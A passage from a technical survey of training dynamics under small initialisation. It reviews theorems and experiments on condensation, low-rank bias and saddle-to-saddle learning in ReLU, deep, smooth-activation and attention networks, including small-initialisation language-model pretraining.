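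Luo and colleagues prove the statements about relative change, but their evidence that neurons condense is experimental. They trained 1,000 neurons on four points on a line. The neurons' directions barely changed at p = 0.5, but at p = 1.75 the neurons that contributed noticeably to the output had gathered in a few directions.

### Perpendicular inputs

Bounding the rank at the end of training requires tracking the neurons as they grow. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, do this for unit-length inputs that are perpendicular to one another. Let D₊ be (1/n) Σ y_i x_i over the examples with positive labels, and D₋ the same sum over those with negative labels. Neurons with positive v that start out active on every positive example align with D₊, and those with negative v that start out active on every negative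 example align with −D₋.

If D₊ is the longer of the two vectors, its group grows first and fits all the positive labels. The weights then stay near a saddle until the other group has grown and fits the negative labels. All other neurons stay small. For α below a threshold, gradient flow reaches zero loss, and as α goes to zero, the final weights converge to a perfect fit with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. That fit is equivalent to a network with two neurons.

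Perpendicular inputs make this tractable because the group's early direction, D₊, is already the right one. A linear map along D₊ gives each positive example an output proportional to its label, so the group only has to grow. In the three-point example, A and B are not perpendicular, and the group had to turn while it grew. Boursier and colleagues identify this overlap between turning and growing as the main obstacle to a more general theorem.

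The first layer ends up close to rank 2, whatever its width. The two groups of neurons point in perpendicular directions, and their sums of squared weights are in the ratio |D₊| to |D₋|, so the layer's stable rank tends to 1 + |D₋|/|D₊|.

The theorem requires at least one neuron of each kind at the start, so the network must be very wide. With 20 positive labels, a random neuron is active on all 20 inputs and has positive v with probability 2^(−21), or about one in two million. Boursier and colleagues expect narrower networks to still reach zero loss, but with more than two directions and without minimising the sum of squares. The threshold on α also shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

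They illustrate the stages with 60 neurons and two perpendicular inputs, (2, 1) with label 1 and (−0.5, 1) with label −1. |D₊| is twice |D₋|, so the second group should take about twice as long to grow. The network left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000.

### Well-separated classes

For classification, *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2024) replaces perpendicularity with a milder condition. Any two inputs with the same label must be less than 90° apart, and any two with different labels more than 90° apart. The strength of the separation, μ, is the smallest absolute cosine of the angle between any two inputs. The points A, B and C satisfy the condition with μ ≈ 0.32.

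Under this condition, a neuron with positive v can gain positive examples and lose negative ones, but never the reverse. It therefore changes its set of active inputs at most n times before it is active on exactly the positive examples or dies. Neurons with negative v do the same with the classes exchanged. For exponential or logistic loss and balanced initial weights, Min and colleagues prove the following:

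- The neurons reach these final sets within a time of order (log n)/√μ, which does not depend on α.
- If each class has at least one surviving neuron, the loss eventually falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t.
- The stable rank of the first layer is at most 2 in the limit of infinite time.

The bound on rank follows from the alignment. Once the neurons have separated, each class has its own group of neurons, all active on every example of that class. Each group is effectively a linear network with one output, so its hidden weights tend to rank one as the loss goes to zero. With two groups, the full hidden weight matrix tends to rank at most two. In classification the weights grow without limit, so what remains of the random initialisation becomes negligible by comparison.

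Here the proof requires little width but a very small initialisation scale α. Among m neurons with positive v, the chance that at least one survives is at least 1 − 2^(−m), or 99.9% for ten neurons. But alignment must finish before the weights become large, and the proof guarantees this only if α is of order width^(−1/2) e^(−(n log n)/√μ) or smaller. Even for ten examples with μ = 0.25, the exponential factor is about 10⁻²⁰, ignoring hidden constants.

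Larger initial weights can work in practice. Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. They subtracted the average image from the inputs, which made the condition hold approximately. The neurons aligned within about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The stable rank ended near 1 rather than 2 because the two class directions were almost opposite.

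### What a third layer changes

*On the Dynamics of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen and Luo, 2024) studies condensation in networks with a smooth activation such as tanh. Such an activation is almost linear near zero, so there are no sectors, and every first-layer neuron has the same target direction, Σ y_i x_i over the whole dataset.

In two-layer networks, each neuron at first turns and grows independently of the others. In three-layer networks, a neuron's growth also depends on the layers above it, and the weights escape from near zero as abruptly as in three-layer linear networks. In the approximate equations, they reach infinity in finite time.

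Chen and Luo prove that all first-layer neurons condense onto the target direction (or its opposite) if training first reaches the "final stage condition". This condition requires, among other things, every neuron's contribution to have the sign that makes it grow. Once met, the condition holds until the approximation breaks down. They do not prove that random weights reach it. In their experiments with 200 tanh neurons per hidden layer, random weights reached it after a long plateau in the loss, and smaller initial weights satisfied it more reliably.

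### Gradient flow can miss a rank-one fit

In the theorems for two-layer networks, training ends with first-layer weights near rank 2, but sometimes rank 1 is enough to fit the data. For example, the function 2 ReLU(x₁) − ½ ReLU(−x₁) also fits A, B and C. Its two neurons point along (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so its first layer has rank 1. Gradient flow does not converge to this function, because a neuron that is active only on C can move only along C.

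Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) formalize this obstacle as a theorem in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*. Their network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and trains with squared error on two examples. Both inputs and both targets have length 1. The angle θ between the inputs lies strictly between 90° and 180°, and the targets are not multiples of each other. A network with a rank-one first layer can always fit such data perfectly, using two neurons that point in opposite directions, each active on one input. But if gradient flow starts from short enough weight vectors and reaches a perfect fit, the first layer has rank 2.

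Their companion theorem, on approximate rank, assumes that the second layer starts at zero and the first layer starts in random directions. With probability at least 2(θ/360°)², gradient flow reaches a perfect fit in which the two weight vectors have comparable lengths and are neither parallel nor opposite. For θ = 120°, this probability is at least 22%, the final angle between the vectors is between 60° and 150°, and their lengths are between 0.87 and 1.42.

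Both theorems still hold as α tends to zero, because they put only an upper limit on the initial lengths and their bounds on the final weights do not involve α. If each neuron starts active on a different input, its weight vector grows along that input and, as α shrinks, ends closer to equalling it, so the stable rank tends to 2/(1 + |cos θ|). This is 1.33 at 120° and 1.01 at 170°. How far the layer stays from low rank therefore depends on the data, and the layer is approximately rank-one when the inputs are nearly opposite.

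Timor and colleagues also did 288 runs with inputs about 90.6° apart and initial weight vectors of length 10⁻⁴. Only 79 runs fitted the data, but all of those ended at rank 2, and none had a stable rank close to 1. The paper describes the result as holding for "most" datasets of two points, although the angle condition holds for only half of random pairs of inputs.

The negative and positive results are compatible because they use different standards for low rank. The maximum rank of a 2 × 2 matrix is 2. A linear network would also need rank 2 to fit these data, since two independent inputs and two independent targets completely determine its product matrix. A ReLU network could fit them with rank 1, but training does not lead to that solution. Its rank is not minimal, but the negative result gives no reason to expect high rank in larger networks. With 100 perpendicular inputs, the theorem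 of Boursier and colleagues still gives a first layer close to rank 2, although the rank could be as high as 100.

That theorem also covers cases where gradient flow does not reach the minimum rank. In one, two perpendicular inputs of length 1 have labels 1 and −a, where a is close to but not equal to 1. Gradient flow ends with one neuron along each input and a sum of squared weights of about 4. Two neurons pointing in opposite directions would fit the data with rank one, but their squared weights would sum to at least about 5.7. Gradient flow therefore reaches a solution with a smaller norm but a higher rank, the reverse of what happens in the 4 × 4 completion problem. Gradient flow does not always minimise the norm either. For a single ReLU neuron, Vardi reports that no non-trivial function of the weights describes which perfect fit gradient flow reaches, though the weights it finds have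 at most twice the norm of the smallest weights that fit.

Timor and colleagues do find a link between small norm and low rank in deep networks. They assume that a network with k layers fits data with one non-negative output, that the root sum of squares of the entries in each of its weight matrices is at most B, and that some input of length at most 1 has a label of at least 1. They then consider a deeper network, with K layers, that is at least as wide and fits the same data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. The ratio of a weight matrix's largest singular value to its root sum of squares is 1 when the matrix has rank one. Averaged over the layers of the deeper network, this ratio is at least B^(−k/K).

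With B = 3 and k = 3, the bound is 0.58 for 6 layers and 0.90 for 30. If all the layers had the same stable rank, that rank could be at most 3 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. With more layers, each one needs to scale the signal less, so its root sum of squares can be close to 1. The largest singular values must still average at least 1 to produce the required output, so the other singular values must generally be small.

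This theorem describes the minimum-norm network, regardless of initialisation scale, and nobody has proved that gradient flow on squared error generally finds that network. Weight decay pushes training towards it by explicitly penalising the sum of squared weights. For classification with logistic or exponential loss, Timor and colleagues prove a similar bound that approaches 1/√2 as depth grows, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 2. Their result assumes that training reaches the best solution of a margin-maximisation problem, but known results guarantee only a point that satisfies the problem's first-order conditions.

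## Deep nonlinear networks

A tanh network with tiny weights behaves almost like a linear network. But ReLU has a bend at zero that remains however small the weights are, so a deep ReLU network stays nonlinear. The theory of linear networks therefore extends to how the weights first escape from zero in networks with smooth activations, but not in those with ReLU. In a deep ReLU network, the first few layers can leave zero with a higher rank than the later ones.

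### Direction and size near zero

Take a ReLU network with L layers, no biases and one output f(x), and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. While the outputs are tiny, the loss is approximately a constant minus

S(θ) = Σ y_i f(x_i),

which measures how well the outputs correlate with the labels. For other losses, the label y_i gives way to minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th output, taken at zero output. Multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, so S is homogeneous of degree L.

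Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, use this property to separate the direction of the weights from their size. Write θ = cρ, where c is a positive number and ρ is a vector of length √L. The squared entries of ρ then sum to 1 per layer on average, so c is the typical size of a layer. Gradient flow on the approximate loss gives

dc/dt = c^(L−1) S(ρ) and dρ/dt = c^(L−2) × (the part of ∇S(ρ) perpendicular to ρ).

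In the second equation, c affects only how fast the direction changes. If training starts from a smaller multiple of the same random draw, the direction therefore follows the same path on the sphere, but more slowly if L > 2. By the time the direction settles, c has grown by a factor that does not depend on the initialisation scale α, so for small enough α the weights are still tiny.

The direction stops moving where ∇S(ρ) is parallel to ρ. If S is positive there, ρ is an escape direction, and its escape speed is s = S(ρ). The size then obeys dc/dt = sc^(L−1). This is the earlier equation for a chain of equal scalar weights, with s in place of the target y, so the waiting times for that chain apply here when divided by s. A network can have many escape directions, and the optimal one has the largest speed, s*.

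### Later layers are closer to rank one

The main theorem of Bantzis and colleagues describes the weights at the optimal escape direction. Let ‖X‖ and ‖y‖ be the root sums of squares of all the training inputs and labels, and let

Q = ‖X‖‖y‖/s* and K = Q√(2 ln Q).

For every layer ℓ with ℓ > K², the following three shares are at most 8K/(√ℓ − K):

- the share of the weight matrix's squared singular values that lies outside the largest one;
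- the same share for the activation matrix, whose columns are the layer's outputs on the training inputs;
- the share of the layer's squared pre-activations (its values before ReLU) that ReLU removes.

These shares shrink like ℓ^(−1/2), so the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks at least as fast as ℓ^(−1/4). The later layers are also nearly linear, because ReLU removes less and less with depth. This bound shows which layers are low-rank, whereas Timor and colleagues' bound for minimum-norm networks covered only an average over layers.

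The proof bounds the size of the network's outputs from above and below. The squared weights sum to L, so the product of the layers' root sums of squares is at most 1. The size of a layer's output is at most the root sum of squares of its weights times the largest singular value of the activations it receives. Across the whole network, the signal therefore shrinks by at least the square root of the product of the activations' stable ranks. It can't shrink too much, because the final outputs must still correlate with the labels at level s*. The product of the stable ranks, over the input and all hidden layers, is therefore at most Q². If Q is 16, for example, at most eight of these matrices can have a stable rank of 2 or more, however deep the network is. At least one of the first ℓ matrices must have a share of at most 2 ln Q/ℓ of its sum of squares outside its largest singular value.

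The second step shows that once the activations are nearly rank-one, all later layers are too. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a rank-one activation matrix amounts to one non-negative number per input. For a fixed sum of squared weights, the remaining layers produce the largest output by passing this number along a single path, and ReLU leaves the number unchanged. If the activations deviate slightly from rank one, the share of later layers outside rank one is at most proportional to the deviation. The first step bounds the squared deviation by order 1/ℓ, so the deviation and the share are both at most of order ℓ^(−1/2).

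Adding layers cannot lower s*, because an extra layer can pass on one non-negative number with a single weight of 1, which uses exactly the extra 1 in the sum of squares. K therefore does not grow with depth, so in a very deep network the theorem covers all but a fixed number of early layers.

That number can be very large. The bound is informative only once it drops below 1, which happens at ℓ = 81K², or around layer 450 for Q = 2. The theorem therefore establishes a trend with depth but gives no useful guarantee for networks of ordinary depth.

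### Eight points on a circle

In *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024), Kumar and Haupt prove that, for ReLU and its powers, some escape directions are exactly rank-one in every hidden layer, whatever the training data and depth. They also show how to build these directions from a smaller problem with a single neuron. In each of 30 random problems with three-layer ReLU networks, gradient ascent on S found hidden weights that were rank-one to within numerical error.

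Bantzis and colleagues show that the fastest direction is not always rank-one. Their example uses a three-layer network and a dataset of eight points spaced evenly around the unit circle. The four points on the axes have label 1, and the four on the diagonals have label −1.

When every layer is rank-one, one neuron per hidden layer is enough to reach the best speed, so we only need to choose where the first neuron points. If it points at 45°, its output is 1 at the data point in that direction, which has label −1, and 0.71 at each of the two neighbouring points, which have label 1. Its output is zero at all the other points, so the speed is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Pointing the neuron along an axis and reversing the sign of the output gives the same speed, and no other angle does better.

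A first layer of rank two allows a faster escape. Let its four neurons compute ½ReLU(x₁), ½ReLU(−x₁), ½ReLU(x₂) and ½ReLU(−x₂). One neuron in the second layer combines them with weights ½, ½, −½ and −½, and the last layer has a single weight of 1. The squared weights in each layer sum to 1, as before, and the network computes

f(x) = ¼ ReLU(|x₁| − |x₂|).

This is ¼ at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and zero at the other six points, so the speed is 0.5. Starting from size c = 0.001, the weights would take about 2,000 units of time to reach size 1 along this direction, and about 2,400 along the best rank-one direction.

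The other two layers have rank exactly one, but the first has two equal singular values, so it is not even approximately rank-one. The first layer therefore does not always share the low rank of later layers. Bantzis and colleagues doubt that a faster direction exists but do not rule it out, and in either case the optimal direction is not rank-one.

This example also shows how loose the theorem's bound is. With s* = 0.5, Q is 16 and K is about 38, so the bound drops below 1 only near layer 115,000. A deeper network might escape faster, which would improve the bound, but it still would not drop below 1 with fewer than about 1,000 layers. This is because the outputs at two neighbouring points cannot differ by more than the distance between the points, which limits the escape speed to about 3.1 at any depth.

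Bantzis and colleagues tested whether training finds the faster direction by running gradient descent on the approximate loss while holding the weights on the sphere. A larger share of runs exceeded 0.414 in wider networks. They conjecture that a wider network is more likely to start with some group of neurons close to the optimal arrangement, which then outgrows the rest. Finding the optimal direction is NP-hard even in shallow networks, so in the worst case the required width might be exponential.

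### Six layers on MNIST

Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST, with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and no biases. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, which corresponds to a variance exponent of p = 2. They divided the step size by the fourth power of the weights' overall length. This cancels the factor c^(L−2) that slows training near zero, which is c^4 for six layers.

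The training loss showed two saddles. After the network left the first saddle, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training. A six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, also had a stronger low-rank bias in its later layers.

These results go well beyond what the theorem guarantees. For six layers, its bound drops below 1 only if Q is less than about 1.035, which would require data that a rank-one network could exploit almost perfectly. The plateaus were less distinct with four layers than with six. Bantzis and colleagues take this as a sign that ReLU networks, unlike linear ones, need depth as well as a small initialisation for clear saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

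### Bottleneck rank

If the first layers of a ReLU network can have high rank while later ones have rank one, the ordinary rank of the weights is a poor measure of progress from saddle to saddle. Bantzis and colleagues propose using the bottleneck rank instead. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) defines the bottleneck rank of a function f as the smallest k for which f = g∘h, where h outputs k numbers, g computes the final output from them, and both are piecewise linear with finitely many pieces. For a linear function, the bottleneck rank equals the ordinary rank of its matrix.

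Another possible definition of a function's rank is the largest rank of its matrix of slopes (its Jacobian) over all inputs. This can be smaller than the bottleneck rank. For example, let f limit each of two coordinates to the range from −1 to 1, and consider only inputs on or outside the square with corners (±1, ±1). At least one coordinate is always at its limit, so the Jacobian never has rank above 1. But f leaves every point on the square's boundary where it is. Any continuous map from a closed loop to a line sends two different points to the same number, so a single number cannot distinguish all the boundary points, and the bottleneck rank is 2.

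Jacot connects the two definitions to deep networks through the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of L layers can represent f. As L grows, this sum divided by L tends to a limit between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. The limit is at most the bottleneck rank because a deep network can compute h in a few early layers and g in a few late ones. The layers between only have to pass on k numbers, which adds k per layer to the sum. This result is about networks with the smallest possible weights, which weight decay favours, and not about small initialisation.

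At the optimal escape direction, a deep network has a similar structure, with possibly a few high-rank layers at the start and then approximately rank-one layers up to the output. Bantzis and colleagues therefore say that the first escape has bottleneck rank one. They conjecture that training then raises the bottleneck rank step by step until the network can fit the data, just as it raises the ordinary rank of a linear network.

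The conjecture is informative only for networks with several outputs, because the bottleneck rank cannot exceed the number of outputs. In the circle example, the bottleneck rank is 1 from the first escape onwards, whatever the network learns later.

The rank a network needs also depends on whether it has biases. Jacot points out that, with biases, a function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set. It can project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then map that line to a bent curve through the required outputs. A search that always found the lowest sufficient bottleneck rank would therefore never go above one, even if the true function had a higher rank. Without biases, the layers after the bottleneck turn a positive number t into t times a fixed vector, and a negative t into |t| times another fixed vector. A network that passes only one number through its bottleneck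 can then predict at most two of the ten MNIST digits. The MNIST network had no biases, so it needed a higher rank to tell all ten digits apart.

### From the origin to the next saddle

The largest gap in the theory of deep ReLU networks is what happens after the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that approximately rank-one layers remain so until the next saddle, but they have not proved this. In linear networks, balanced rank-one weights stay balanced and rank-one throughout training, but ReLU networks generally preserve only the weaker form of the balancedness law. The full law holds at a layer whose pre-activations are all non-negative. Later layers nearly meet this condition at the optimal escape direction, but the theorem does not show that they continue to do so.

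Shrinking α brings a linear network closer to rank one at the escape, but in a ReLU network it brings the weights closer to an escape direction, which may not itself be rank-one. Greater depth reduces this deviation from rank one in the later layers. A proof of persistence would be easier if optimal escape directions were *exactly* rank-one after some fixed layer, as they are in the circle example. Bantzis and colleagues expect this to be true in general, and prove it for at least one optimal direction if the optimal speed stops increasing beyond some depth.

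More is known about homogeneous networks whose gradients change continuously with the weights. This class includes linear networks and networks with squared ReLU, ReLU(z)², but not ordinary ReLU networks. Kumar and Haupt prove that when the degree of homogeneity L is above 2, the weights stay within a constant multiple of α for a time of order α^(−(L−2)). By the end of that time, either their direction is close to a point ρ where ∇S(ρ) is parallel to ρ and S(ρ) is not negative, or they have shrunk to a small fraction of α. The random draw determines which of these happens.

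The proof divides the weights by α and measures time in units of α^(−(L−2)). The true gradient flow then differs from gradient ascent on S only by a term of order α^L, so the two stay close for any fixed amount of rescaled time. This proves that the weights converge in direction, but not that they become low-rank. In one experiment, though, the first layer of a two-layer squared-ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons became rank-one while the loss had barely changed, with only one neuron clearly different from zero.

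In *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) study training after the weights escape the origin. They assume that the initial weights lead to an escape direction that has positive speed and is a sufficiently sharp local maximum of S on the sphere. As α goes to zero, training after the escape follows the same path as training that starts exactly along that direction. If this path ends at a saddle, a network with small enough α also passes close to that saddle.

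Their two-weight example, with loss (w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)², works like the earlier example with a diagonal target. The escape direction is the w₁ axis, and the path along it ends at the saddle (2, 0). Weights that start small and equal pass close to this saddle before converging to (2, 1).

For feed-forward networks, Kumar and Haupt also show that, under certain conditions, weights that are zero in the escape direction remain close to zero until training reaches the next saddle. If only one neuron per hidden layer is active, this keeps the hidden weight matrices close to rank one. The theorem does not cover training beyond that saddle, and their assumption about gradients still excludes ReLU, although their experiments suggest some of the findings extend to it.

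### Smooth activations and the number of small layers

For smooth activations such as tanh, near-linearity makes it possible to estimate the time of the first escape. Rawal and DeWeese start from the balancedness law, which fails for these activations when the weights are large. They derive an exact formula for the failure. The difference between two adjacent layers' sums of squared weights changes at a rate proportional to a weighted average of

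zσ′(z) − σ(z),

where σ is the activation function and z is a neuron's input. This expression is zero for linear and ReLU neurons. For tanh it is about −⅔z³ near zero. At z = 0.01 it is roughly 15,000 times smaller than z itself, but at z = 1 it is −0.34. A similar formula holds for the full matrices in the balancedness law. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the imbalance created in this way stays negligible until the network has left zero, so balance holds approximately for the whole escape.

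The theorem covers a network with one output, trained on squared error. The network's first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. The signal strength Γ is the length of the average of yx over the data. With one output, Γ is the only nonzero singular value of the input-output correlation matrix M.

The escape times follow the earlier equation for a chain of equal scalar weights, with r in place of the depth and Γ in place of the target. The table gives the general result, up to constant factors, and the time for the small weights to grow from 0.001 to 0.1 in a ten-layer chain where Γ = 1 and the other weights multiply to 1:

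| Layers that start small (r) | Escape time | Time in the ten-layer chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | 0.1 |
| 2 | log(1/ε)/Γ | 4.6 |
| 3 | ε^(−1)/Γ | 990 |
| 4 | ε^(−2)/Γ | 500,000 |
| 10 | ε^(−8)/Γ | about 10²³ |

For r ≥ 3, the escape time is of order ε^(−(r−2))/Γ. Total depth, width and the choice of smooth activation affect only the constant factor.

The number of small layers also determines where low rank appears. Near zero, the main part of each layer's gradient has rank one, so the small layers grow along a single direction and become approximately rank-one. If they have reached a small size ϑ at the escape, the other layers have moved by at most order ϑ², so those layers remain close to their random initialisation and keep their high rank.

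Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula by fitting the constant factor at one value of ε for each r and predicting the escape times at other values. The predictions closely matched the escape times in simulations for r from 1 to 6, and in training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 inputs. With r = 4, they also compared tanh with GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. Over a fivefold range of ε, the fitted constant varied by less than 10% for each activation.

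The theorem assumes that the network's initial output is positively correlated with the linear part of the target, which not every random draw satisfies. It also requires Γ > 0. On the eight-point circle, the inputs with label 1 sum to zero, and so do those with label −1, so Γ is zero and the theorem does not apply. ReLU networks can still escape on those data, at speed 0.5, because their bend at zero lets them respond to patterns that no linear function can detect.

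### Why several features leave zero together

A target may combine several features, each a nonlinear function of the input along its own direction. Rawal and DeWeese prove that a network with one output learns the linear parts of all these features in a single escape. By contrast, linear networks with several outputs learn the strongest feature first and the others later.

While the weights are near zero, training depends on the target only through the average of yx. With one output, this average is a single vector that combines contributions from every feature. The network's linear approximation grows along that vector, so its correlations with the features grow in fixed proportions. For example, if the inputs are white and the target has two features of strengths 2 and 1 along perpendicular directions, the vector points along (2, 1). The network's correlation with the stronger feature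 then stays at about twice its correlation with the weaker one as both grow.

If the same two features belonged to separate outputs, M would have two singular values in the ratio 2 to 1, and a two-layer linear network would learn the features one after the other. Rawal and DeWeese do not resolve what happens in deep nonlinear networks with several outputs.

Because the contributions add as vectors, features can also cancel. If two equally strong features have directions 60° apart, Γ is 1.73 times as large when they have the same sign as when they have opposite signs. The network therefore takes about 1.7 times as long to escape when the signs are opposite, although neither feature is weaker. Across 18 conditions, predictions based on Γ had an average error of 0.8%, compared with 49% for predictions based on the sum of the features' separate strengths.

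The network learns the features together in this sense, but only partly, because the first escape captures only the part of the target that a linear function can express along one direction. The network still has to fit the features' nonlinear parts, which may involve new directions and further plateaus. The small-weight analysis no longer applies at that stage, because the layers that started small have grown.

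## Attention layers and language models

In a linear network, all the neurons grow along the same few directions, so the layer as a whole has low rank. In a simplified kind of attention layer, one unit grows first while the others stay near zero, and the random initial weights determine which one. Full language models mix the two kinds of growth. If their weights start small enough, the weights become low-rank for a while, but their rank rises again later in training.

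### One head outgrows the others

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector. Its attention layers pass information between positions in the sequence. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head has a key matrix K, a query matrix Q and a value matrix V. With the token vectors as the rows of a matrix Z, a head outputs

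softmax(ZQKᵀZᵀ)ZV.

The matrix ZQKᵀZᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the head uses these numbers to average the rows of ZV.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a head outputs ZQKᵀZᵀZV. Every term in this product contains one key weight, one query weight and one value weight. The output is therefore quadratic in the key and query weights taken together, and near zero the gradient for each weight is proportional to a product of two other small weights. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², the same kind of growth as in the three-index tensor model. Its solution is

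v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

Suppose two heads start at 0.002 and 0.001:

| Time | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.0013 |
| 450 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| 490 | 0.1 | 0.00196 |
| 499 | 1 | 0.002 |

When the first head reaches size 1, the second has only doubled. Under the linear equation dv/dt = v, the second would always be half the size of the first. In the quadratic case, even a small initial difference grows into a large gap. If the heads start at 0.0011 and 0.001, the second is at about 0.011 when the first reaches 1.

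Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer models that have one output and units quadratic in their incoming weights. They analyse the approximate equations that hold when the weights are near zero, with Gaussian starting weights of standard deviation α. When one unit reaches a constant size, all the others are almost surely still of order α. The theorem assumes that the data matrix in these equations is symmetric and has both positive and negative eigenvalues, but does not require a gap between them.

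As in a linear network, training then approaches the best fit of a narrower network, here one with a single head, and the loss plateaus until another head outgrows the rest. If each unit's weights form one row of a matrix, that matrix is close to rank one after the first escape in both kinds of network. In the linear network most rows are large and nearly proportional to one another, whereas in linear attention only one row is large.

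The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or heads | Little effect, once there are enough | Shorter plateaus |
| Equal singular values in the data | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

More heads shorten the plateaus because the largest of many random starting sizes lie closer together. In the example above, a head starting at 0.001 would reach size 1 at t = 999, 500 units of time after the first head. A head starting at 0.0018 would reach it only 56 units after the first. These estimates ignore how the first head changes the errors that drive the second. The plateaus remain even when the singular values are equal, because the heads still start at different sizes.

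Some linear attention models have no intermediate saddles. If each head uses a single merged matrix in place of QKᵀ, one head can express everything that several can, so training does not pass through a sequence of narrower networks.

In ordinary softmax attention, tiny key and query weights make all the scores close to zero, so the softmax gives every position nearly the same weight. The head then outputs nearly the average of the rows of ZV, and exactly that average if K and Q are zero. In practice, the head also multiplies this result by an output matrix. The value and output matrices therefore initially act like a two-layer linear network applied to averaged tokens, and the separation between directions applies to them.

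*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) examines a small two-layer transformer with variance exponent p = 1.6. The first attention layer spread its weight almost evenly over the preceding tokens, and its value matrix had one singular value much larger than the others.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, prove that softmax attention learns in stages if its weight matrices are diagonal. They train only the key, query, value and output matrices of each head. The network's output then depends on these weights only through products u_i v_i, where one factor comes from a key matrix and the other from the matching query matrix, or one from a value matrix and the other from the matching output matrix. Gradient flow gives

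du_i/dt = g_i v_i and dv_i/dt = g_i u_i,

where g_i is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the product u_i v_i.

This is the two-weight example again, except that g_i depends on all the weights through a nonlinear network. Near a saddle, the g_i are almost constant, so each pair grows exponentially at its own rate. The first pair reaches a size independent of α after a time of about ln(1/α)/|g_i|. It then settles quickly, which changes the rates of the other pairs, and the loss plateaus until the next pair becomes large.

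For example, suppose α is 10⁻⁴ and two pairs have rates 2 and 1. The first pair reaches size 1 at t ≈ 4.6, when the second is at 0.01. The second then takes another 4.6 units of time to reach size 1 if its rate stays at 1, but only 1.2 if learning the first pair raises its rate to 4.

By the theorem, as α goes to zero, at most one new product u_i v_i becomes nonzero in each stage. Because the matrices are diagonal, at most one head in one layer gains rank in each stage, and the gain is at most one, in either its key–query product or its value–output product. When the weights start near zero, a value–output entry has to become active first. A head with zero value or output weights contributes nothing, whatever its attention pattern, so its key–query entries have zero gradient.

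The diagonal assumption is strong because it fixes the possible directions in advance, so training only determines which of them grow. In ordinary weight matrices, the singular directions can turn as the weights grow. The proof also assumes that one pair always becomes large before the others, that each resting point is a strict local minimum for the weights already active, and that small disturbances do not change where a stage ends. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these conditions in simulations of a single head. The strict-minimum condition can fail for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, because the weights may grow without limit.

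In their larger experiments, they dropped the diagonal assumption and trained every layer with Adam. They trained vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. For each head, they measured the stable rank of the *change* in the key–query and value–output products since the start of training. This stable rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with the rank of the initial weights.

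Such a change need not make the weights themselves low-rank. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite an earlier finding that transformers trained from default initialisation do not have low-rank weights, and consider it consistent with their own finding.

In a six-layer vision transformer with eight heads per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, the change during training had low rank at every initialisation scale tested, including the default, and its stable rank was lower when the scale was smaller. These measurements fit the theorem but do not confirm that rank rises one step at a time, because stable rank varies smoothly and would also rise gradually if several directions grew together.

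### Small initialisation in language-model pretraining

In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), Hang, Yao and colleagues tested whether smaller starting weights help in more realistic training. They trained transformers with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token in 36 billion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia, code and mathematics. They set the standard deviation of each matrix's starting weights to width^(−γ), where width is the matrix's number of inputs, so p = 2γ.

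Hang and colleagues compared the usual p = 1 with p = 2. At a width of 2,048, the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.022 with p = 1 and 0.0005 with p = 2. The smaller starting weights gave a lower validation loss at every model size, but the improvement shrank from about 0.05 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. They attribute this to two standard parts of the architecture.

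Before each attention or feed-forward layer, the network normalises the token vector by dividing it by √(m + ε), where m is the mean of the vector's squared entries and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. This is meant to give the entries a size of about 1. At a width of 2,048, m starts at about 5 × 10⁻⁴ for p = 1 but at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for p = 2. The common choice ε = 10⁻⁵ is about 40 times the value for p = 2, so the entries come out at about 0.15 in that case. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the loss by about 0.038 for p = 2 and by only 0.001 for p = 1.

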